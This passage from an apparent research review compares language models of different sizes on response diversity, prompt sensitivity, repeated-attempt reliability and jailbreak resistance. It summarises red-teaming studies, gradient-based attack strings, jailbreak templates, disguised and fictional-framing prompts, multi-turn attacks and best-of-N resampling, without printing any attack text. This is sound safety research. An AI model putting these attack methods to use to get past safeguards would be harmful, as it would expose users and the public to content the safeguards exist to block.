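Padmakumar and colleagues chose these families because their training text is public. They asked each model to continue children's stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects, and took one response to each of 250 prompts per task. For each response they measured originality, the share of its four-, five- or six-word sequences that never occur in the training data, and had GPT-4o rate its quality. They combined the two with a harmonic mean:

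novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so neither original nonsense nor a well-written passage copied from the training data scores well.

OLMo-7B scored higher on average than OLMo-1B on all three tasks, and Pythia-12B scored higher than Pythia-6.9B on two. Most of OLMo's improvement came from quality. On stories, its quality rose from 0.61 to 0.77, while originality in five-word sequences stayed at about 0.37. On poetry, however, its originality rose from 0.32 to 0.41 and quality was almost unchanged. Pythia-12B's stories were lower in quality than Pythia-6.9B's, at 0.60 compared with 0.65. These results cover only two pairs of models. GPT-4o's ratings agreed moderately with people's, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.62.

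A model's responses can be novel without being diverse, if it writes the same original line of poetry every time, or diverse without being novel, if it recites ten different nursery rhymes. Padmakumar and colleagues took only one response per prompt, so their results cannot show whether the larger models repeat themselves when given the same prompt again.

Post-training also affects novelty and diversity between responses differently. The post-trained version of OLMo-7B scored higher on novelty than its base model, with gains in both quality and originality on every task. But Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the diversity between responses in the later Olmo 3. The size comparison of OLMo and Pythia used base models, while NoveltyBench tested post-trained ones, so the two findings about size do not conflict.

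### Consistency when the wording or order changes

Variety is useful when a customer asks for a novel recommendation, but the answer to who wrote *The Moonstone* should not change when the customer adds "please". Larger models might handle such changes in wording better because they recognise more reliably that two wordings mean the same thing.

The test with the widest range of model sizes partly supports this. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. Their framework, PERSIST, covers 25 models according to the abstract but 29 according to the methods section. Each model rated 71 statements from 1 to 5, in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to zero for this comparison, so the changes in ratings came mainly from question order rather than sampling.

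Ratings varied less as model size increased, and the trend was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Models above 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points. For comparison, a model that gives a rating of 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3.

Part of the gain in consistency may come from the rating scale. Larger models also gave more extreme ratings, with higher scores on traits such as agreeableness and lower ones on traits such as narcissism, and ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of ratings with average m cannot exceed √((m − 1)(5 − m)), which is 2 for an average of 3 but only 0.87 for an average of 4.8. A model that leans more strongly towards agreeable answers will therefore tend to look more consistent, even if the order of the questions affects it just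 as much.

Among the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the statements made ratings significantly more variable than reordering alone did. The difference was not significant among the 19 smaller models. Tosato and colleagues also found that reasoning generally made ratings more variable, because models produced different justifications on different runs and reached different conclusions. In Parikh's census, reasoning made answers more conventional. Both findings can hold, since a model that reasons may choose the same obvious tree every time but reach different views of its own personality.

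In an earlier version of their paper, from 2025, Tosato and colleagues report that keeping previous questions and answers in the conversation made models under 50 billion parameters much less consistent and larger models more consistent. A small model's consistency in a single exchange may therefore be a poor guide to its consistency in a long conversation.

Larger models are not clearly more or less consistent than smaller ones when consistency is measured by accuracy on a whole benchmark. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested ten models on five benchmarks, using four versions of the prompt, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. The correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. Three model families had two sizes each, which gives 15 comparisons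 across the five benchmarks. The larger model had the bigger gap in ten, the smaller model in three, and two were ties.

Some individual gaps were large. Moving the instruction from next to the text to a place before it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 47 percentage points on a news-classification benchmark and Mistral-7B's by 45 points on movie reviews. Phi-4-mini, with about half as many parameters as Mistral-7B, lost only 6 points on the reviews. The same change made little difference on the two reasoning benchmarks. A small gap can also mean that a model is guessing, because guesses score about the same whatever the wording of the question.

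Much smaller models can be very sensitive to the prompt, though models of the same size can differ widely. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 easy science questions with 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. Two models of half a billion parameters, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, both averaged about 61 per cent accuracy, but one varied by 8 percentage points across the 32 prompts and the other by 26. Most of the variation in Qwen2.5-0.5B came from the number of examples, and most of that in Qwen2-0.5B from the wording. The corresponding models with 1.5 billion parameters varied by only 2 and 4 points, but they were also right about 85 to 89 per cent of the time, which left them less room to vary.

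Larger models have a clearer advantage in consistency on individual questions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and two with 8 billion, then tested each on the same questions in 5 to 15 different wordings, depending on the benchmark. The variance in each question's score across wordings was several times higher in the small models. With the best training methods, it was about 0.06 in the small models and below 0.03 in the large ones. For the small models, the best methods were two new ones that roughly halved the variance.

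The choice of measure may explain why this result looks so different from the ten-model audit. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54 per cent of the effect of wording was specific to the question, so a version that helped with one question hurt with another. These effects partly cancel out in the accuracy for a whole benchmark. When Sadrieh compared only the best and worst wording for each benchmark, the gap was 29 points for the small Llama model and 22 for the large one, but it was wider for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one.

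However, the models were trained differently, which weakens the comparison. Sadrieh updated all the weights of the small models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the large ones. The larger Qwen model also kept its original output layer, while the larger Llama model did not. Sadrieh cites an earlier study in which the larger model varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.133 for Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

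Current models still change their answers when the same question is repeated. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked eight recent models about 119 positions. A model's answers to the same question disagreed 13 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Answers from different models disagreed more often, 22 per cent of the time. The eight models come from different developers, so the range is weak evidence about the effect of size.

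### Getting it right every time

Small inconsistencies add up when a user needs several correct answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several leading providers on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Under the strict score, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

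The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Random errors would produce most of this drop. A model with a 97 per cent chance of being right each time gets four in a row right 88.5 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). At 96 and 98 per cent, the figures are 85 and 92 per cent.

Each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family when given four attempts, so its failures were intermittent and another try could have corrected them. If a model had always failed the same few families, its strict score would have stayed close to its single-try score. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

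Weaker models lost far more. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues single out, the lowest strict score was 18.6 per cent, although every one of the 12 got at least one answer right in four attempts for 98.5 per cent of families or more. Random errors would also explain this, since a model with a 66 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get all four right about 19 per cent of the time and at least one right about 99 per cent of the time. The test included both flagship models and cheaper, faster ones, but most developers do not publish their models' sizes, so these scores cannot show how reliability changes with parameter count.

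### Why larger models vary less

One possible explanation is that larger models make sharper predictions. This is plausible for questions with one right answer, since a model that has learned who wrote *The Moonstone* assigns little probability to other authors. It is less convincing for open-ended prompts. If people asked to name a tree give many different answers, a better predictor should reproduce that spread.

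Parikh's tests of two OLMo models at successive stages of training support this objection. Each model gave 20 answers to every prompt, and the table shows the average entropy, in bits, of the answers.

| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

Before post-training, the larger model's answers were slightly more varied than the smaller model's, equivalent to about nine equally common answers compared with eight. After post-training, they were less varied, at about 2.1 compared with 2.7. This difference, which was in the expected direction, appeared only during supervised fine-tuning. In PERSIST, larger models gave steadier ratings but were not significantly more certain of each rating, which also gives little support to the idea that their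 predictions are sharper.

Post-training is therefore a better explanation for open-ended prompts. Developers may post-train larger models more, or the same post-training may reduce diversity more in a larger model. A larger model can fit its training examples more closely, so it may also copy their lack of variety. The OLMo figures would support the second explanation if the two recipes were identical, but the models belong to different releases, and Parikh ran the larger one at reduced numerical precision.

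The training recipe can affect diversity more than model size does. Tülu 3 8B, which is close in size to OLMo 3 7B, finished post-training with an entropy of 3.00 bits, more than twice OLMo's 1.43. Its base model also had higher entropy than OLMo's, at 3.92 bits, but Tülu lost much less during post-training. The difference between Tülu and OLMo 3 7B is several times larger than the difference between the two OLMo models.

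Errors also inflate the diversity scores of small models. If a model gets a request wrong in ten different ways, NoveltyBench counts ten different answers. This probably explains much of Llama 3.2 1B's score, since its different answers are of low quality. Errors explain inconsistency too, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question is more affected by how the question is worded.

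But errors cannot explain the whole trend. The smallest Gemma 2 model gave almost twice as many different answers as the largest and had higher utility. Mistakes are also rare on prompts as simple as "Name a tree", yet Nemotron 3's answers to such prompts became less varied at each step from 30 to 550 billion parameters. Only about 1 per cent of the smallest Nemotron model's answers were unique to it, so its extra variety came almost entirely from ordinary answers that the larger versions gave less often.

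## Jailbreak resistance across model sizes

Among models with safety training, larger ones are often harder to jailbreak than smaller ones from the same family. This advantage varies by attack and disappears in some tests. The evidence comes from studies that measured size and robustness but not response diversity.

### Early results

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to chat with assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and try to provoke harmful replies. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated the success of each from 0 to 4.

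Each size came in four versions. The first was a base model prompted with one example dialogue, and the second was prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third generated 16 responses each time and showed the worker the two that a preference model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on the same preference model.

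Of the four versions, only the one trained with reinforcement learning became significantly harder to attack as model size increased. The other three showed no trend, so adding parameters did not improve resistance on its own. The version that selected among 16 responses was the hardest to attack at every size, though often by giving evasive answers.

Three model sizes are limited evidence of a trend, and about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also paired each assistant with a preference model of the same size, so the largest assistant was trained with the largest preference model. This pairing is unlikely to fully explain the trend, because the version that selected among responses used the same pairing and showed no trend.

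*HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found no effect of model size on attack success rates. Its size comparison covered models from six families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Success rates were similar within families but very different between them, and the paper attributes the differences between families to training data and methods.

HarmBench counted any clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack, even if the attempt was faulty, so that small models would not look safe merely because they were incompetent. For requests for copyrighted text, however, only the actual text counted. The largest models were less robust to these requests, probably because the smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

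HarmBench shows how much training can matter when size stays the same. One of its attacks uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a harmful reply more likely. This attack succeeded 31.8 per cent of the time against Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and 30.2 per cent against the 13-billion-parameter one. It succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been adversarially trained against it, though this training helped less against attacks that work differently.

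### Classifiers without safety training

Howe and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes by testing mostly classifiers, which only have to choose between two labels. After they replaced the output layer of each base model, the Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The smallest Pythia model identified spam with at least 98 per cent accuracy and the largest with 99 per cent, so differences in ability hardly affect the comparison between sizes on that task.

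There were six classification tasks. Two used ordinary text, one to spot spam and the other to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Two involved choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two assistant responses. The last two were small puzzles about whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. All the attacks added a short string to the input. The weakest used random tokens, and the two stronger ones used automated search.

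Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length puzzle, size made no difference.

The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5, which Howe and colleagues tested on four of the six tasks. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and they showed no obvious benefit on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because Qwen2.5 has a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that its very large training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

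The seventh task was closer to a real jailbreak. Howe and colleagues sent harmful questions with an attack string attached to the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training. GPT-4o judged whether the models answered. On this task, robustness increased steadily with size.

Howe and colleagues attribute the Instruct models' steadier trend to safety training, but those models also wrote responses instead of choosing labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Still, the explanation fits Ganguli and colleagues' finding that size helped only after reinforcement learning.

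### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5 per cent at every size.

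Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because the reduction in examples was too small to offset the extra computation per example. A model with ten times as many parameters uses less computation in training only if it needs less than a tenth as many examples. The gap in robustness between larger and smaller models did not widen during training, though larger models that started out more robust remained so.

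Developers cannot know every future attack, so it matters whether this protection carries over to new ones. Howe and colleagues trained models against the gradient-based attack and then tested them in other ways:

| Test after training | Result by size |
|---|---|
| A weaker search-based attack | Protection carried over at every size |
| The same attack, with the string placed 90 per cent of the way through the input | Larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving |
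| The same attack, with the string at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Small models gained more than larger ones when the training attack was weak. After training on random strings, they became somewhat more robust to the gradient-based attack, whose success rate fell from above 95 per cent to below 75 per cent. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to bring a success rate down from nearly 100 per cent, but that the larger models started below that level.

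### The cost of attack and defence

Attackers and developers can both spend more on computation, so Howe and colleagues also examined which side gains when both do. They took an attack success rate of 2 per cent and plotted the computation an attacker needed to reach it against the computation the developer had spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to

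attack compute = c × (defence compute)^s

where s is the slope of the line and c is a constant for each model. If s is 1, a developer who doubles the defence budget forces the attacker to double theirs. If s is 0.5, the attacker has to spend only 41 per cent more.

For Pythia on the spam task, the slope was below 1 at every size, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

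However, the lines for larger models were higher, meaning that an attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it extrapolates far beyond their classifiers, which had at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models also take more compute to run, so an attack that has to query them many times needs more compute even if they are no harder to fool.

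The two budgets are also hard to compare directly, because a developer does adversarial training once, while these attackers have to run a new attack for every input. Some attackers do hardly any work because they copy a published jailbreak.

### Published jailbreaks on twelve models

Pal tested published jailbreaks on models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in a jailbreak template. The table shows how often the requests succeeded and the shift in log-odds, which allows a fairer comparison between models with different starting rates.

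| Model | Parameters | Plain | Wrapped | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 |
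| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 |

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, have no published sizes. The success rates on wrapped requests were 13.4 per cent for Flash and 9.4 per cent for Pro.

In both Qwen2.5 and Llama, requests wrapped in jailbreak templates succeeded much less often against larger models. But the templates raised the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9 in all twelve models, whatever their size, which multiplied the odds by about 6 to 18.

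Most of the larger models' advantage existed before the attack, because they complied less often with plain requests. The log-odds of compliance for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models differed by 2.0 on plain requests and 2.8 on requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, so about 70 per cent of the final gap was already there. In Llama, it was about 77 per cent. The larger models were only slightly better at resisting the templates themselves, and even that difference may come from judge error. On average, the templates raised the log-odds by 0.33 more in the small models than in the large ones, but by only 0.03 more when Pal assumed that the judge caught 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of failures.

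The models ranked almost exactly the same on plain requests as on wrapped ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A developer could therefore use plain requests to choose between models, but not to estimate the risk, since DeepSeek-V3 complied with fewer than one in fifty plain requests and about one in eight wrapped ones.

Larger models did not comply more evenly across topics. The smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with 88.3 per cent of wrapped requests about cybercrime and 54.4 per cent of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 14.8 and 6.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's gap is much smaller in percentage points but larger relative to its overall compliance rate, although each topic had only about 80 prompts.

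### Exceptions to the trend

Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was much more robust than other models of its size. Wrapped requests succeeded against it less than half as often as against Llama 3.2 3B, and about half as often as against the larger Qwen2.5 7B. To test whether incoherent replies had distorted the results, Pal subtracted all of them from the success rates, as if the judge had wrongly counted every one as a success. This gave Phi-3.5-mini a rate of 16.2 per cent, close to the 15.3 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B. The other small models still scored between 36 and 44 per cent, so by Pal's figures Phi-3.5-mini kept its lead over them, although Pal concludes that it did not.

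Pal also looked for an explanation inside the models by measuring how easily a simple classifier could separate internal activations for refusals from those for compliance. The measure was Cohen's d, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their spread. For Phi-3.5-mini, it fell from 6.78 on plain requests to 3.97 on requests wrapped in the templates, so the groups remained well separated. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so the groups largely overlapped. This suggests that the templates blurred the distinction between refusing and complying in the weaker model. However, Phi-3.5-mini is more than seven times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the comparison does not explain why Phi-3.5-mini did better than models of its own size.

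Mixtral is an exception in the other direction. It has 47 billion parameters, but wrapped requests succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Llama 3.1 70B. But it uses only about 13 billion parameters per token, and by that count its result fits between those of the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. It is also the oldest of the twelve models, so less advanced safety training could explain the result equally well. Its mixture-of-experts design alone does not explain the result, because DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and was among the most robust.

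### Quantisation, hosting and decoding

Pal tested small and large models under different conditions. Those under 8 billion parameters ran locally with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. The larger ones ran on commercial services, which used their own decoding settings and may have added safety filters. Phi-3.5-mini used greedy decoding, while the small Qwen2.5 and Llama models sampled at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.6. The Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters also come from different releases.

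Two comparisons in the table avoid these problems. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models ran at the same precision with the same decoding settings, and so did the two Llama 3.2 models. The success rate on wrapped requests fell by 19.6 percentage points between the Qwen2.5 models and by 11.8 points between the Llama models. Both differences are too large to be sampling noise.

The smaller model in each pair also gave more incoherent replies. Subtracting these from the success rates shrinks the differences to 0.8 points in Qwen2.5 and 4.5 points in Llama. The gap between the small and large models remains after this deliberately harsh adjustment, with rates of about 40 and 16 per cent respectively if Phi-3.5-mini is left out. The evidence for a size effect is therefore weaker within the pairs, where hosting and quantisation are the same, than between the small and large models, where they differ.

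Studies can also report different results for the same small model before any attack. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B failed to refuse about 44 per cent of plainly harmful questions, while in Pal's study only 11.8 per cent of plain requests succeeded. The two studies used different questions and different judges. Pal counted a success only if the model did what was requested, which a very small model may fail to do even when it does not refuse.

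### Attacks that larger models did not resist better

Pal suggests several reasons why HarmBench found no effect of size, including that it tested no very small models. The lack of small models cannot be the full explanation, because the success rate of Pal's attacks also fell from 51.2 to 12.6 per cent between Qwen2.5's 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which are within HarmBench's size range. The type of attack may matter more, since Pal used fixed templates, while many of HarmBench's attacks searched for a prompt that would work on a particular model.

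Results from DeepSeek models support this explanation. Pal cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek in which the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from about 33 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent at 32 billion. Al Hasan and Biswas found the reverse for toxic prompts with no jailbreak added.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. Attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With only seven models, a correlation must reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The result is therefore consistent with either a substantial effect of size or no effect.

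The difference in resistance between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B depended on the type of attack. Prompts that presented the harmful request as hypothetical or fictional succeeded 82 per cent of the time against the 3B model and 26 per cent against the 8B model. Prompts that encoded or disguised the text of the request succeeded 60 per cent of the time against both. Across all seven models, the success rate of these disguised prompts ranged from 56 to 72 per cent, and was 62 per cent on the largest, Phi-4-14B.

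These rates are provisional because Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked their judge against human labels. The judge was Phi-4-14B, the largest model in the comparison, so it also graded its own responses. Most of the responses it flagged were only partly harmful, and it rated 2.6 per cent of all responses as fully harmful. A simpler judge that searched for refusal phrases put Llama 3.1 8B's rate at 40.8 per cent instead of 18.4 per cent, largely because it missed 49 refusals written with curly apostrophes. The simpler judge ranked the models differently but gave almost the same correlation with size, about −0.63.

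Larger reward models were not consistently harder to attack either. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2 in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. One attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score rose at all. The others edited a bad response until it scored higher than the good one. The table shows the attacks' success rates.

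| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |
| Simple spelling and word-order edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word swaps chosen using the model's gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The inserted sentence worked about four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest, though it rarely worked on any of them. The middle-sized model was the most robust to all three kinds of editing, so robustness does not automatically improve with size. However, this result provides little direct evidence about jailbreaks, because these models give scores instead of writing responses and had no refusals for an attacker to overcome.

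Training had a much larger effect than size on how often the inserted-sentence attack succeeded. Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the attack succeeded against it 2.33 per cent of the time. When they included examples of inserted sentences in training, the rate fell to 0.03 per cent.

### The attacker's ability

A model's attack success rate also depends on the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would write jailbreaks, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with 29 targets. For each pair, they used the most successful of four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per harmful request.

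They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder targets. For a given target, success depended on the capability gap, which is the difference between the two scores in log-odds:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The median relationship across targets was

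logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The next table shows what this formula predicts for two attackers and three targets.

| | Target scores 40% | Target scores 60% | Target scores 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 60% | 65% | 31% | 8% |
| Attacker scores 80% | 91% | 71% | 31% |

The weaker attacker's success rate falls from 65 per cent against the least capable target to 8 per cent against the most capable. But if the attacker improves as much as the target, the rate stays at 31 per cent. A study that uses the same attacker or templates on every model may therefore show larger models becoming safer, even though they would face stronger attackers in practice. Better open models also make existing systems less safe, because anyone can use them to write attacks.

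Within a model family, larger models usually score higher on capability, but a newer small model can outscore an older large one. The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also came close to predicting the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were more capable than any of the attackers.

Four early Llama models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B) were much more robust than their test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually intensive safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. They left these four models out of the median relationship, so the formula describes models with more typical safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

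Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They represented a human tester as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8 per cent. This stand-in is questionable because a person can discover a new type of attack and reuse it, which the four tested methods do not. An attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in social-science subjects than to its scores in science and technology, possibly because persuading a model draws on some of the same abilities.

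Multi-turn attacks can also succeed against very large models. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) found that they succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but that turning on reasoning cut this to 42 per cent.

### When size helps

Larger models are most consistently better than smaller ones at resisting jailbreaks when they have had safety training and both face the same attack. Under those conditions, size is probably a proxy for several other advantages. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model learns more from each safety example. Larger models are also usually more capable, which may help them recognise the real purpose of a disguised request. In comparisons like Pal's, the larger models may also have had newer or better safety training.

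Developers can give a model some of these advantages without adding parameters. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model resisted attackers far more capable than itself, and HarmBench's adversarially trained Mistral model did better against the gradient-based attack than a Llama 2 model almost twice its size. Adding parameters without safety training helped much less in the base models Ganguli and colleagues studied and in Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers.

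To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give every model in a family the same safety training and run them all at the same precision with the same decoding settings. They would also need to vary the attacker's strength. Ganguli and colleagues came closest to the first condition, but they tested only three sizes and used human attackers whose ability stayed the same.

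## How much responses vary under attack

Two bookseller's assistants can each give away a book's ending in 10 per cent of their responses to disguised requests, but with the spoilers spread differently. One has a 10 per cent chance of giving a spoiler on every request. The other gives the ending away every time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. A test with one response per request gives both about the same score, but an attacker who can repeat each request will get spoilers from the first assistant on many more requests.

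### What repeated sampling reveals

The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k, subtracts the chance of k refusals in a row from 1 to get the chance of at least one success. For the erratic assistant, p is 0.1 on every request, so ten attempts produce at least one spoiler on 65 per cent of requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For the consistent assistant, p is 1 on a tenth of the requests and 0 on the rest. The formula gives 1 for the first group and 0 for the second however large k is, so the share of requests that produce a spoiler stays at 10 per cent.

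These are the two extremes. If a model complies in 10 per cent of samples overall, then after ten attempts it will have complied at least once on between 10 and 65 per cent of prompts, and a test with one sample per prompt cannot show where in that range it falls. Even a second sample helps, because both responses would be spoilers on 1 per cent of requests for the erratic assistant and on 10 per cent for the consistent one.

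Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that the success probabilities of different prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). For a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts broken at least once is then approximately

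1 − c × N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many prompts almost never succeed, so extra attempts add little. The next table applies the model to two distributions that both average 10 per cent, and compares them with the two assistants.

| How the 10 per cent is spread over prompts | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Success in all 10 |
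|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on every prompt | 65% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Slightly unevenly (α = 1, β = 9) | 53% | 92% | almost 0 |
| Very unevenly (α = 0.1, β = 0.9) | 26% | 41% | 1.3% |
| Always on a tenth, never on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Rankings based on one attempt can therefore reverse with more attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. From 100 attempts per prompt, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

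The last column of the table follows *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a prompt as broken only if every attempt succeeds. By that measure, the consistent assistant is the weaker of the two. It is a good measure of how reliable an attack is, but an attacker who wants the ending needs only one of the ten attempts to succeed.

A model that looks safe in a single test can fail when the same requests are repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. In their main benchmark, none succeeded according to any of three judges. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, a judge that looks for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, and a language-model judge counted at least one for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues had found something similar at a temperature of 2,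 but this test used 0.8, the software's default.

The gap between 100 and 50 per cent arises because the phrase-matching judge also counts incoherent and irrelevant text as a success. The lower figure is also uncertain, because false positives accumulate. With 100 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of responses would report a success on about half of the requests even if no attack had worked.

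### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often refusals change. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. The prompts were plain requests from two public benchmarks, with no jailbreak added. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

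The label changed at least once on 18 to 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. The table shows the share of prompts on which the label changed among the five seeds at each temperature, and among all 20 responses.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
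| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Higher temperatures made decisions less stable, but most responses to a prompt still agreed. Larsen's stability index is the share of responses with the most common label. Measured within each temperature, it fell from an average of 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The largest model was the most stable, but it was also the only Gemma model, so the result is almost no evidence about the effect of size.

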